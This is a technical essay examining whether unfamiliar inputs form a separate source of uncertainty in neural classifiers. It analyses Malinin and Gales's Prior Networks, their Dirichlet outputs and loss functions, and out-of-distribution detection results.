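# Distributional uncertainty in neural classifiers: are unfamiliar inputs a separate source of uncertainty?

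## The Prior Network proposal of 2018

A neural classifier is a network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list. It can be unsure of the label because the classes overlap, because limited training data leave its parameters poorly determined, or because the input is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers usually call uncertainty from overlapping classes "aleatoric" and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge "epistemic". They disagree about whether unfamiliar inputs cause a separate kind of uncertainty or only more of the epistemic kind.

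Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales, engineers at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2018 for treating it as separate. They came to the subject through language testing. An automatic grader of spoken English will eventually have to grade a candidate whose accent, first language and mistakes are unlike anything in its training data. In an exam that matters, a human examiner should regrade such candidates, but the system must first identify them. Malinin, Ragni and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Uncertainty into Deep Learning for Spoken Language Assessment*, built a neural grader that outputs a grade and a variance, and trained the variance directly. The target variance was the ordinary spread of grades for real candidates. They also generated artificial candidates from a statistical model of the real ones and gave them a larger target variance, which rose with distance from the centre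 of the training data. They trained the grader on 4,300 candidates for a business-English test and tested it on 224 others. When human graders took over the tenth of candidates with the highest variance, the correlation with expert grades rose from 0.871 to 0.902. Under the same rule, the correlation for a Gaussian process, a classical method whose variance normally grows with distance from the data, rose from 0.876 to 0.897.

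The trick worked, but a high variance could now mean either that grades for candidates of this kind vary a lot or that the training data contained no such candidates. The difference hardly matters for deciding when to call in a human examiner, but a year later Malinin and Gales decided that it matters in general. Their criticism of existing methods includes their own grader.

### The argument

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, argue roughly as follows:

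1. A classifier's uncertainty has three separate sources: the classes overlap (data uncertainty), the training data leave the parameters poorly determined (model uncertainty), or the test input comes from a different distribution than the training data (distributional uncertainty).
2. Existing methods fold distributional uncertainty into one of the other two.
3. The right response to an uncertain prediction depends on the source of the uncertainty.
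4. A classifier should therefore represent each source by a term of its own.

"Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks" defines distributional uncertainty by starting from the set of all possible inputs, such as every image of a given resolution. The training data come only from one region of that set, the domain of interest, and everything else is out of domain. A classifier trained inside the domain has no basis for labelling an input from outside it. If nobody knows beforehand which region a test input comes from, this adds uncertainty that has no explicit term in the usual Bayesian formula for prediction.

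This makes "out of distribution" a yes-or-no fact about an input, but in practice it depends on the application. The third reviewer of *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) made this point in the NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviews. The reviewer wrote that in speech recognition a foreign language, an unknown word and an unfamiliar background noise can each count as out of distribution, and that detection rates vary a good deal with the choice. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts, and in Malinin and Gales's method that is whoever picks the out-of-distribution training examples.

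What about the claim that existing methods conflate the sources? Malinin and Gales have two groups of methods in mind. Bayesian methods and ensembles average the predictions of many plausible networks:

p(class | x, D) = ∫ p(class | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here x is the input, D the training data and θ the parameters of a network. The factor p(θ | D), called the posterior, combines a prior (how plausible each setting of the parameters was before any data) with the evidence of the training data. It describes model uncertainty, and Malinin and Gales observe that it does not depend on the test input. It therefore cannot explicitly represent how unfamiliar that input is. Unfamiliarity shows up only indirectly, when the sampled networks give different predictions far from the training data. They often do, but this depends on the prior over parameters, the architecture, the training data and the approximation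 used to compute the integral, so it is hard to guarantee for every outlying input.

The observation about p(θ | D) is correct but proves less than it seems to. Two straight lines fitted to the same cloud of points nearly coincide inside the cloud and diverge outside it. The uncertainty about the lines is the same everywhere, but its effect on the prediction depends on the input. The objection about the missing guarantee remains, but it applies to the approximations and priors people use with neural networks. It does not yet show that treating unfamiliarity as part of model uncertainty is a mistake.

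The other group of methods trains a single network to give confident predictions on training data and flat ones, with all classes equally likely, on outliers. Kimin Lee and colleagues had done this for classifiers, and the spoken-English grader applies the same idea to a numerical output. The charge of conflation is correct for this group, because the network gives the same flat prediction for an input where all the classes overlap as for an input that belongs to none of them.

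The 2018 paper supports the premise about different responses with little more than a mention of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the inputs for which it would be most useful to buy labels. Malinin (2019) explains in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment* that buying labels adds knowledge in an unfamiliar region but is pointless where classes overlap, because no number of labels will separate them.

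This is a good reason to separate data uncertainty from the other two, but not to separate model uncertainty from distributional uncertainty, since more labels reduce both. One possible reason to separate those is that a digit classifier should refuse to answer when given a photograph of a lorry, however many labelled digits it has been trained on, whereas an odd but genuine 7 calls for more examples of 7s. This argument does not appear in the 2018 paper, and Malinin and Gales soon stopped insisting on three sources. Malinin's thesis has two, data uncertainty and "knowledge uncertainty", and uses the latter name interchangeably with distributional uncertainty. In a footnote, Malinin concedes that "epistemic" normally also covers uncertainty from sparse data inside the domain, and adopts a narrower meaning that leaves this out. In the same month, Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence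 Training of Prior Networks*, gave knowledge, epistemic and distributional uncertainty as three names for one thing.

### A layer between the network and the label

The formal proposal is to put one more distribution into the Bayesian formula. Write μ for a list of class probabilities, one per class. Then Malinin and Gales have

p(class | x, D) = ∬ p(class | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

and they assign the three factors, from left to right, to data, distributional and model uncertainty.

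μ is like a die, possibly loaded, with one face per class, and p(class | μ) describes a roll of that die. A network with parameters θ assigns the input x a bag of dice, p(μ | x, θ), from which one die is drawn and rolled. The factor p(θ | D) describes how sure one is about which network, and so which bag, is right. For a familiar input of a clear class, all the dice in the bag are heavily loaded in nearly the same way. For a familiar input where the classes overlap, the dice are also alike, but fair. For an unfamiliar input, the bag holds dice of every kind.

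One can average out parts of this structure without changing the predicted label probabilities. Averaging out μ replaces each bag with a single die that has the average loading. This gives the older Bayesian formula, but it loses the difference between a bag of fair dice (data uncertainty) and a bag of dice loaded in every direction (distributional uncertainty). Malinin and Gales describe the older formula as the special case in which every bag contains exactly one die. Averaging out θ instead pours all the bags into one. This keeps all the dice but loses the difference between variety within the bags (distributional uncertainty) and variety between them (model uncertainty).

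The predicted probabilities depend only on the mean of p(μ | x, θ). Each training label is like a single roll of a die drawn from a bag, with a new die drawn for every roll. Such rolls can't distinguish a bag of fair dice from a mixed bag with the same average. Labels alone therefore determine only the mean of p(μ | x, θ), and most of the method's difficulties arise because something else has to determine the rest of the distribution.

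### How the entropy divides

The formula has three factors, but factors multiply, and a user wants to know how much of the uncertainty about this input comes from each source. Information theory gives an answer in the form of a sum. Let y be the label, and hold the input and the training data fixed. The total uncertainty is the entropy H[y] of the predicted label probabilities, which is zero when one class is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. The values here are in nats (natural logarithms). The mutual information I[y;μ] is the amount by which that entropy falls, on average, once one knows μ. So by definition, with E for the average over μ,

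H[y] = E H[y|μ] + I[y;μ]

Once the die is in hand, it makes no difference to the roll which bag it came from. In symbols, y does not depend on θ given μ, and so learning θ on top of μ adds nothing: I[y;μ] = I[y;μ,θ]. The chain rule for mutual information splits the joint term in two:

I[y;μ,θ] = I[y;θ] + I[y;μ|θ]

Putting the lines together gives

H[y] = E H[y|μ] + I[y;μ|θ] + I[y;θ]

The first term, data uncertainty, is the average entropy of the individual class distributions. The second, distributional uncertainty, is how much the class distributions vary within a single model's prediction for an input. The third, model uncertainty, is how much the average class distribution differs between models.

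An example with two classes and two equally weighted networks shows how this works. Each network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over lists of probabilities. Dir(1,1) makes every split of probability between the two classes equally likely, while Dir(99,1) puts nearly all its weight on splits that give the first class close to 99%. In the first scenario, both networks output Dir(1,1). In the second, one network outputs Dir(99,1) and the other outputs Dir(1,99).

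| | Both output Dir(1,1) | Dir(99,1) and Dir(1,99) |
|---|---|---|
| Data: average entropy once μ is known | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Distributional: spread of μ within each network | 0.193 | 0.004 |
| Model: difference between the networks | 0 | 0.637 |
| Total entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The predicted probabilities are fifty-fifty in both cases, so an ordinary classifier would show no difference, but splitting the uncertainty into separate terms does. If two networks each put a flat distribution over μ, they agree completely and the model term is zero. If each network is nearly certain but they favor opposite answers, the model term accounts for almost all of the uncertainty.

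The mathematics is sound, and it answers part of the conceptual question, because "distributional uncertainty" names a definite quantity in a classifier with all three layers. But the measure usually used for it in the literature on these networks, I[y;μ], can also include model uncertainty. When I[y;μ] is computed after averaging over θ, it is the sum of the last two terms of the split, the distributional and model terms. In the table it is 0.193 for the networks with flat outputs and 0.641 for the pair that contradict each other, even though the pair has almost no distributional uncertainty. Both *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) and *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) write the measure in this averaged form and call it distributional uncertainty. They then assume that a single trained network is enough, which sets the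 model term to zero, so the problem no longer shows in the formula.

Malinin and Gales define their own measure for a single network. For an ensemble of ordinary classifiers, which has no middle layer, they compute I[y;θ] instead. Their appendix labels this quantity model uncertainty, though they also use it as the ensemble's score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Comparing the two measures is a fair test of how well each detects such inputs, but they estimate different terms.

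### The Dirichlet output

Malinin and Gales use the name Prior Network for a network that outputs a distribution over μ. In a footnote to his thesis, Malinin says that "Posterior Network" would have been the better name. The distribution can in principle belong to any family, but Malinin and Gales chose the Dirichlet because its averages have closed-form expressions. A network that outputs a Dirichlet is called a Dirichlet Prior Network.

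For K classes the network produces K positive numbers α₁, …, αₖ, and the density at μ is proportional to the product of the class probabilities, each raised to the power of its α minus one. The mean probability of a class is its α divided by the total α₀. This total, called the precision, measures how tightly the distribution gathers around the mean. One can read the α's as imaginary counts of labels seen at this input. With three classes, the possible values of μ fill a triangle with one class at each corner. The network is meant to produce a sharp peak at a corner for a clear case, a sharp peak in the middle for overlapping classes, and a flat distribution over the whole triangle for an unfamiliar input.

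The Dirichlet distributions Dir(34,34,34) and Dir(1,1,1) both have a mean of one third for every class, so a classifier that reports only the mean gives the same output for both. The values below come from the closed-form formulas.

| | Dir(34,34,34) | Dir(1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 102 | 3 |
| Entropy of the mean | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Average entropy once μ is known | 1.089 | 0.833 |
| Mutual information | 0.010 | 0.265 |
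| Expected pairwise divergence | 0.020 | 0.667 |
| Differential entropy | −3.45 | −0.69 |

The mutual information is the difference between the two rows above it, and for a Dirichlet it equals

I[y;μ|θ] = −Σ (αₖ/α₀) · (ln(αₖ/α₀) − ψ(αₖ+1) + ψ(α₀+1))

where the sum runs over the classes k and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The expected pairwise divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between two independent draws of μ. Differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet itself. It can be negative and makes sense only as a comparison, and it is largest when the Dirichlet is flat. Malinin and Gales recommend it for spotting unfamiliar inputs, and the plain entropy or the top class probability for spotting likely mistakes.

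All the measures of spread in the table rank the two distributions correctly, but the mutual information does so in a slightly odd way. In the flat case, 0.833 of the 1.099 nats of entropy count as data uncertainty, even though the classifier is supposed to have no information about the input, including about class overlap. This happens because a die drawn at random from the full range of dice is usually not very heavily loaded. Mutual information is largest when every die always lands on one face, as Malinin and Gales note, and a flat Dirichlet is far from that. Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which has most of its weight near the corners, has a mutual information of about 0.844. With ten classes, the flat Dirichlet's mutual information is only 0.374 out of 2.303. So even when a Prior Network behaves exactly as intended, the "data" part of its entropy on an unfamiliar input results from using the flat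 distribution to represent ignorance, and does not estimate how much the classes overlap there.

The pairwise divergence has an even simpler formula, (K − 1)/α₀, which depends only on the number of classes and the precision. A Dirichlet Prior Network thus adds just one number to the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier. Malinin notes that one could instead give a classifier an extra output for the probability that the input lies inside the domain, and train it on outliers. One output would then measure data uncertainty and the other unfamiliarity. This works in his experiments on artificial data. He calls it an ad hoc version of a Prior Network, and he thinks the Dirichlet adds a common framework, in which the extra number translates into nats of uncertainty about the label. That translation is useful to anyone who wants to add the sources up, but it has no clear benefit for someone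 who only wants to know whether an input is unfamiliar.

### What fixes the precision

An ordinary classifier already computes a full set of parameters for a Dirichlet distribution. Its last layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the exponentiated logits are taken as the Dirichlet parameters αₖ, with sum α₀, then the softmax output αₖ/α₀ is the mean of that Dirichlet. Can the precision, α₀, then be read off any trained classifier?

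The sum of the α values computed from an ordinary classifier's logits would be meaningless, because ordinary training does not determine it. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and that probability depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies each α by the same factor, which leaves the mean and the loss unchanged. For example, three logits of 0 give Dir(1,1,1) and three logits of about 3.53 give Dir(34,34,34), but the cross-entropy is 1.099 for both, whichever label is correct. Training therefore does not favour either distribution, which is another instance of the indeterminacy of the middle layer.

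Malinin and Gales therefore specify the answer. Every training example gets a target Dirichlet, and training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that target and the network's output. The loss has two parts:

- For an example from the training data, the target is sharp and sits close to the corner of the correct class. They set its precision by hand and found 1,000 to be a good value. For a handwritten 3 among the ten digits, the target α is 991 for the class "3" and 1 for each of the other nine.
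- For an outlier, the target is flat, with every α equal to 1. They justify this by the principle of insufficient reason: with no grounds to favour any list of class probabilities, treat all of them as equally likely.

The target gives the wrong classes small values rather than zero because putting all its weight exactly at the corner would make the loss very hard to optimise.

Training requires outliers, but the true distribution of everything outside the domain is not available. Malinin and Gales generate artificial outliers for simple images and use a second dataset for more complex images. Following Lee and colleagues, they want the outliers close to the edge of the training data, so that the network learns a boundary that encloses the domain. They acknowledge that it is less clear how to synthesise suitable outliers for sequences and graphs, and they would like a method that does not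 need them.

After such training, the precision on a familiar digit should be near 1,000, because the researchers chose that target. They chose 100 for their network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so the higher precision does not mean that the digit network has ten times the evidence. Nor can α be read as a count of labels. As Malinin explains, a target of this kind is what a Bayesian would hold after starting from a flat Dirichlet and then observing the correct class many times, 990 times for the handwritten 3, whereas the training set contains one label for that image.

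In effect, the network learns to classify inputs as "like the training data" or "like the outliers", and it outputs the result as a precision. This can be very useful, but the distributional term then depends on the outliers chosen for training. Only experiments can show whether it also rises for other kinds of unfamiliar input. Malinin and Gales showed in 2019 that the divergence in the original loss lowers the precision where classes overlap, although it should stay high there, so they reversed the direction of the divergence.

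### The layer that the method drops

In the 2018 paper, Malinin and Gales introduce three layers of uncertainty, but they then set model uncertainty aside because, they write, the work is about data and distributional uncertainty. They replace p(θ | D) with a point estimate, which puts all the probability on a single trained network θ̂.

The first NIPS reviewer was unimpressed. "There is no model uncertainty in this paper", the review says, so why discuss it? By the reviewer's account the point estimate wipes out the hierarchy that the preceding pages had built up. What remains is a softmax over the output of a neural network, with "very little to do with Bayes". The reviewer also saw the work as a fairly straightforward transfer of the 2017 method from a normal distribution to a Dirichlet, and thought that the experiments might be too easy to show anything. (The second reviewer liked the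 idea but also found the data trivial and asked for results on CIFAR-10, which the paper's appendix now has.)

The reviewer is right about the point estimate, and the entropy decomposition shows how much it matters. With a single network, I[y;θ] is zero whatever the data. If we train and keep only the first of the two earlier networks, which output Dir(99,1) and Dir(1,99), the total entropy is 0.056 nats, of which 0.052 is data uncertainty and 0.004 is distributional uncertainty. By every measure in the paper, this is a confident prediction on a familiar input. The 0.637 nats of model uncertainty appear in neither term, so the user has no way to find out that an equally good network would have given the opposite answer.

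However, the objection applies to the networks rather than the concept. The same reviewer found the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" unhelpful and called data, model and distributional uncertainty much clearer and well defined. The complaint was that the paper defines three sources of uncertainty but its networks express only two. That seems to me a fair verdict on the 2018 method, and it makes the later retreat to two sources easier to understand.

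Some later descriptions suggest that the precision can also represent model uncertainty. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of this family of methods, illustrates model uncertainty with a somewhat spread-out Dirichlet and distributional uncertainty with one that covers the whole triangle. On that reading, the two sources differ only in degree, and a middling precision could come from a shortage of training data or from a mildly unusual input. The 2018 training targets don't distinguish these cases, since they contain one high precision and one flat distribution, with nothing in between. The survey's text is more careful than its illustration, stating that a point estimate rules out the earlier Bayesian approach of estimating epistemic uncertainty through the distribution over parameters.

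Malinin and Gales note that one could train an ensemble of Prior Networks, which could restore the missing layer. Each network would have its own Dirichlet, so all three terms of the split could be computed. Ulmer and colleagues name Haussmann and colleagues (2019) and Zhao and colleagues (2020) as works that combine the two approaches. Running several networks takes more computation, however, and avoiding this was one of the advantages that Malinin and Gales claimed over ensembles.

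## Separating class overlap from unfamiliar inputs: three Gaussians and noisy digits

A score can detect unfamiliar inputs well without separating the sources of uncertainty. If the classes hardly overlap, nearly every uncertain prediction is for an unfamiliar input, so the entropy of the predicted label probabilities detects those inputs about as well as any finer measure. Testing whether a score separates class overlap from unfamiliarity requires a mix of unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones that are hard to classify. Malinin and Gales built two such tests in 2018, one with artificial points and one with handwritten digits.

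### Three clouds of points

The first test has three classes of points in a plane. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud, and the three centres are equally far apart. The clouds stay separate when the standard deviation σ is 1 and overlap when it is 4. Malinin reports in his thesis that the average entropy of the true class probabilities is 0.002 nats at σ = 1 and 0.706 at σ = 4, out of a possible 1.099. So even a classifier that used the true class probabilities would often be uncertain at σ = 4.

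Malinin and Gales trained a small Prior Network, with one hidden layer of 50 units, on each version. They then mapped the entropy of the predicted label probabilities and the differential entropy of the Dirichlet over the plane. At σ = 1 the two maps look the same, low where the data lie and high elsewhere. At σ = 4 the entropy is high both where the clouds overlap and far away from all of them, so a high value could come from either. The differential entropy stays low over the whole region of the training data and rises outside it.

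This is the behaviour that Malinin and Gales wanted, but it is weak evidence. The result is a set of pictures, and using two-dimensional data avoids the hardest part of the method, which is finding good outliers to train on. When Malinin repeated the experiment for his thesis, he used training outliers that formed a thin shell around the clouds, and he warns that such ideal outliers are possible only with toy data. The 2018 maps also omit the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities, which the paper labels "Distributional Uncertainty".

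### Clean images

For real images, Malinin and Gales first used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale handwritten digits, as the familiar data and OMNIGLOT, handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, as the unfamiliar data. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). The Prior Network reached 100% with either entropy or differential entropy, and 99.5% with mutual information. But an ordinary network's entropy already reached 98.8%, so there was little room for improvement.

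The CIFAR-10 photographs were harder. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), LSUN (scenes such as bedrooms) and TinyImageNet (objects in 200 classes). One competing method was a dropout ensemble, which runs a single trained network many times, each time with a random subset of its units switched off.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Dropout ensemble, entropy | Prior Network, differential entropy |
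|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| LSUN | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.6 |

These are clear gains, and the error rate is only half a point higher (8.5% instead of 8.0%). But they don't show whether the Prior Network can separate class overlap from unfamiliar inputs, because all of its measures, including plain entropy, score within half a point of each other on each set of unfamiliar images. Malinin and Gales acknowledge this and explain that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are too distinct for the choice of measure to matter.

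It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the Dirichlet. The Prior Networks had seen outliers in training and their competitors had not. According to the appendix of Malinin and Gales, the training outliers were:

- for the MNIST network, artificial images from a factor analysis model, a simple linear model of the digits whose variance they increased to push the images towards the edge of the data;
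- for the CIFAR-10 network, the photographs of CIFAR-100, which have the same format but show a hundred other kinds of object;
- for a network trained on SVHN, the photographs of CIFAR-10.

The first NIPS reviewer of Malinin and Gales's paper complained that the experiments "lack controls". One useful control would have been an ordinary network trained to assign equal probability to every class on the same outliers, as Kimin Lee and colleagues had done. If that network had performed equally well, the benefit would have come from training on outliers rather than from the Prior Network. Malinin's thesis also omits this comparison, on the grounds that Prior Networks generalise such methods. Even if they do, the comparison is needed to measure how much the generalisation adds.

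### Digits in heavy noise

Malinin and Gales then made the digits hard to read by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the inputs, in both training and evaluation. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this standard deviation is one and a half times the distance from black to white. The table gives the AUROC for telling OMNIGLOT characters from MNIST digits.

| Score | Without noise | With noise |
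|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Dropout ensemble, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Dropout ensemble, mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior Network, entropy | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Detection using the entropies falls almost to chance, as expected if noisy digits are about as hard to label as foreign characters. Detection using the differential entropy hardly falls. I think this is the best evidence in the 2018 paper that a network can separate difficult familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

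The mutual information result is surprising. Malinin and Gales write that entropy and mutual information both "fail to successfully discriminate" in strong noise, but the network's mutual information scored 22.3%, far below the 50% an uninformative score would get. In about 78% of pairs, the network assigned more "distributional uncertainty" to the noisy digit than to the OMNIGLOT character. Their remark also leaves out the dropout ensemble, whose mutual information still reached 79.1% although the ensemble had never seen an outlier.

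Malinin and Gales write that they added the noise "during both training and evaluation on the MNIST dataset", but they don't make clear whether they also added it to the OMNIGLOT images. If only the MNIST images were noisy, a network could score well just by telling noisy images from clean ones.

How can two measures of the same Dirichlet distribution disagree so badly? Differential entropy peaks at the flat Dirichlet, but mutual information peaks when all the weight is in the corners. For K classes, the differential entropy equals

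−ln (K − 1)! − KL(network's Dirichlet ‖ flat Dirichlet)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ranking inputs by differential entropy is therefore the same as ranking them by how close the network's output is to the flat target, which is what it learned to output for outliers. Any departure from the flat target lowers the score, whether the Dirichlet gathers around one point or piles up in the corners. If the network outputs corner-heavy Dirichlets for noisy digits and nearly flat ones for OMNIGLOT characters, the mutual information will rank them the wrong way round and the differential entropy will rank them correctly. The 2018 training loss gives good reason to expect this.

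### Two labels and one Dirichlet

The fault that Malinin and Gales found in 2019 in their 2018 loss lies in the direction of its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The loss used the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ network), which is large if the network puts little density anywhere the target puts a lot. The reverse divergence, KL(network ‖ target), is large if the network puts density where the target has little. For a single training example, both are smallest when the network outputs the target. Where classes overlap, similar inputs carry different labels, and the two divergences are minimized by different outputs.

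Suppose inputs of a certain kind belong to each of two classes half of the time. In the 2019 set-up with a target concentration of 100, examples with the first label have the target Dir(101,1) and examples with the second have Dir(1,101). The network can't tell these examples apart, so it has to give them all the same output. Ideally, this output is sharply concentrated on a probability of one half for each class.

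The reverse divergence gives this result because its average over the two labels is smallest when the network matches the geometric mean of the two target densities. A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the class probabilities, so taking the geometric mean averages the exponents. Here the exponents (100, 0) and (0, 100) average to (50, 50), which gives Dir(51, 51), with a precision of 102.

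The forward divergence makes the network match the arithmetic mean of the densities instead, which has one peak in each corner and almost nothing in between. A Dirichlet can pile up in both corners only if both its parameters are below 1. By symmetry the best fit is Dir(a,a), and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

ψ(a) − ψ(2a) = ½[ψ(101) + ψ(1)] − ψ(102) ≈ −2.604

where ψ is the digamma function. The solution is a ≈ 0.211, which means a precision of about 0.42. The flat target for outliers has a precision of 2.

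| | Clear case | Overlap, reverse loss | Overlap, forward loss | Outlier target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | Dir(101,1) | Dir(51,51) | Dir(0.21,0.21) | Dir(1,1) |
| Precision | 102 | 102 | 0.42 | 2 |
| Mutual information | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.457 | 0.193 |
| Differential entropy | −3.63 | −1.59 | −1.92 | 0 |

With the forward loss, precision and mutual information both rank an input from a region of class overlap as more unfamiliar than an input that is actually unfamiliar. Only differential entropy still ranks the outlier as more unfamiliar. For the overlap region, the network should have learned the equivalent of a bag of fair dice, but it learned a bag in which half the dice nearly always land on one face and half on the other. Labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these two bags, and training with the forward loss produces the wrong one.

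The same calculation works for ten digits with the 2018 target precision of 1,000. For a noisy image that is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, the best Dirichlet under the forward loss has a precision of about 1.8. Its mutual information is about 1.13 nats, compared with 0.37 for the flat target, and its differential entropy is about −39, compared with −12.8. Even the predicted label probabilities are wrong, with the 3 and the 8 getting 17% each and the other eight digits sharing the remaining two thirds. The entropy of this prediction is 2.25 nats, hard to distinguish from the 2.30 of a flat one.

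This would explain all three of the Prior Network's results on noisy digits: the entropy near chance, the mutual information below chance and the differential entropy near 100%. According to the appendix of Malinin and Gales, the digit network was trained on the divergence alone, without the ordinary cross-entropy term they added for CIFAR-10, which also supports the explanation. Still, the explanation is an inference. Malinin and Gales never mention the 22.3% in their 2019 paper. The closest they come is a remark in an appendix that the behaviour of differential entropy under the forward loss is consistent with their earlier results. The calculation also assumes that the network can output the best Dirichlet for every kind of image, which a real network may not be able to do. Repeating the noisy-digit experiment with the reverse loss would test the explanation directly, but the 2019 paper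 doesn't include that experiment.

They did repeat the experiment with the overlapping clouds, this time also mapping the mutual information. Under the forward loss, it was higher along the class boundaries inside the data than outside the data. The estimated data uncertainty was uniform across the clouds, when it should have peaked where they overlap. Under the reverse loss, both maps came out as intended. Malinin found the same fault in the forward loss even at σ = 1, where the classes overlap only along thin boundaries. He also found that the reverse loss needed ten times as much weight on the outliers as on the training data, so it still needed tuning.

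The repair complicates the 2018 advice. Based on their new maps, Malinin and Gales suggest that differential entropy measures unfamiliarity in a network trained with the forward loss, but that it measures total uncertainty in one trained with the reverse loss. The right score for detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the training loss and can't be determined from the three-layer formula.

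### The new loss on photographs

Prior Networks classify more accurately when trained with the reverse loss than with the forward loss. On CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales report error rates of 14.7% with the forward loss and 7.5% with the reverse loss, compared with 8.0% for ordinary networks and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. The 2018 network had reached 8.5% using the cross-entropy term, which they left out here. On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 28.1% with the reverse loss, compared with 30.4% for ordinary networks and 26.9% for the ensemble. They list no CIFAR-100 result for the forward loss, which they describe as difficult to use with many classes.

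They now used mutual information throughout to detect unfamiliar images. They again used CIFAR-100 as the training outliers for the CIFAR-10 networks, and they used TinyImageNet for the CIFAR-100 networks. The table gives the AUROC.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Ensemble | Prior Network, forward loss | Prior Network, reverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
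| CIFAR-10 / TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the reverse loss beats the forward loss by three or four points on LSUN and TinyImageNet, while the difference on SVHN is well within the variation between runs. The comparison with the ensemble slightly favors the Prior Networks, because mutual information was not the ensemble's best score. In Malinin's thesis, the ensemble's plain entropy reaches 92.9% on SVHN, 94.3% on LSUN and 91.5% on TinyImageNet. The Prior Networks still do better, but only by about a point and a half on LSUN.

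The same thesis also reports the entropy of the reverse-trained networks for CIFAR-10, and its score is within 0.1 points of the score for their mutual information on all three sets. As in 2018, we can't tell from these images whether the network separates class overlap from unfamiliarity. The direct evidence that the repaired mutual information separates them comes from the three clouds of points.

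In the last row of the table, the CIFAR-100 network detects LSUN scenes perfectly but does little better than guessing on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble trained without outliers gets 76.5%. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier's accuracy and the choice of training outliers, not the loss. This seems plausible, since training on TinyImageNet does not necessarily help a network distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. But it means that a user has to guess in advance what kind of unfamiliar input the network will receive.

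Malinin shows how much depends on that guess. He trained digit networks with the reverse loss and the artificial factor-analysis outliers, then tested them on clean OMNIGLOT characters. Their mutual information scored 94.1%, below the 97.9% of an ordinary network's entropy. The OMNIGLOT characters ranked as least unfamiliar resembled digits, and Malinin suspects that the artificial outliers were too crude to teach the networks the difference. When he replaced them with OMNIGLOT characters from other alphabets, the score rose to 100%, even with only 2,720 training characters from five alphabets.

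## A Bayesian classifier with unlimited data: is a third term needed?

A Prior Network has to train on unfamiliar inputs, and its results depend on the choice of those inputs. A Bayesian classifier might not need them, just as different straight lines fitted to the same cloud of points diverge outside the cloud even if the data contain no outliers. On this view, an unfamiliar input is one for which the data don't determine the prediction, and "distributional uncertainty" is another name for model uncertainty in a region without data. If that is right, the three-layer formula of Malinin and Gales needs only two layers.

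One way to test the objection is to let the training set grow without limit while every example still comes from the training distribution. Model uncertainty comes from limited data, so it should disappear. But a digit classifier trained on a billion digits can still receive a photograph of a lorry. If unfamiliar inputs are still possible after model uncertainty has disappeared, the uncertainty they cause can't be model uncertainty.

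### The posterior collapses

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They define epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is the model term I[y;θ] in the three-way split of the entropy. With unlimited training data, the posterior over the parameters collapses and this term vanishes, even though out-of-distribution inputs still exist. The underlying problem, they argue, is that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels to assign, not where the input came from.

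The Bernstein–von Mises theorem supports the premise that the posterior collapses. As *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) summarises it, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its width shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The theorem requires a well-behaved model that contains the truth. Neural networks break the first condition because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function, so there is no single best setting for the posterior to concentrate around. This alone does not weaken the argument, because two networks that differ only by such a swap agree on every input, including unfamiliar ones. The argument fails only if networks can agree on everything in the training domain and still disagree elsewhere.

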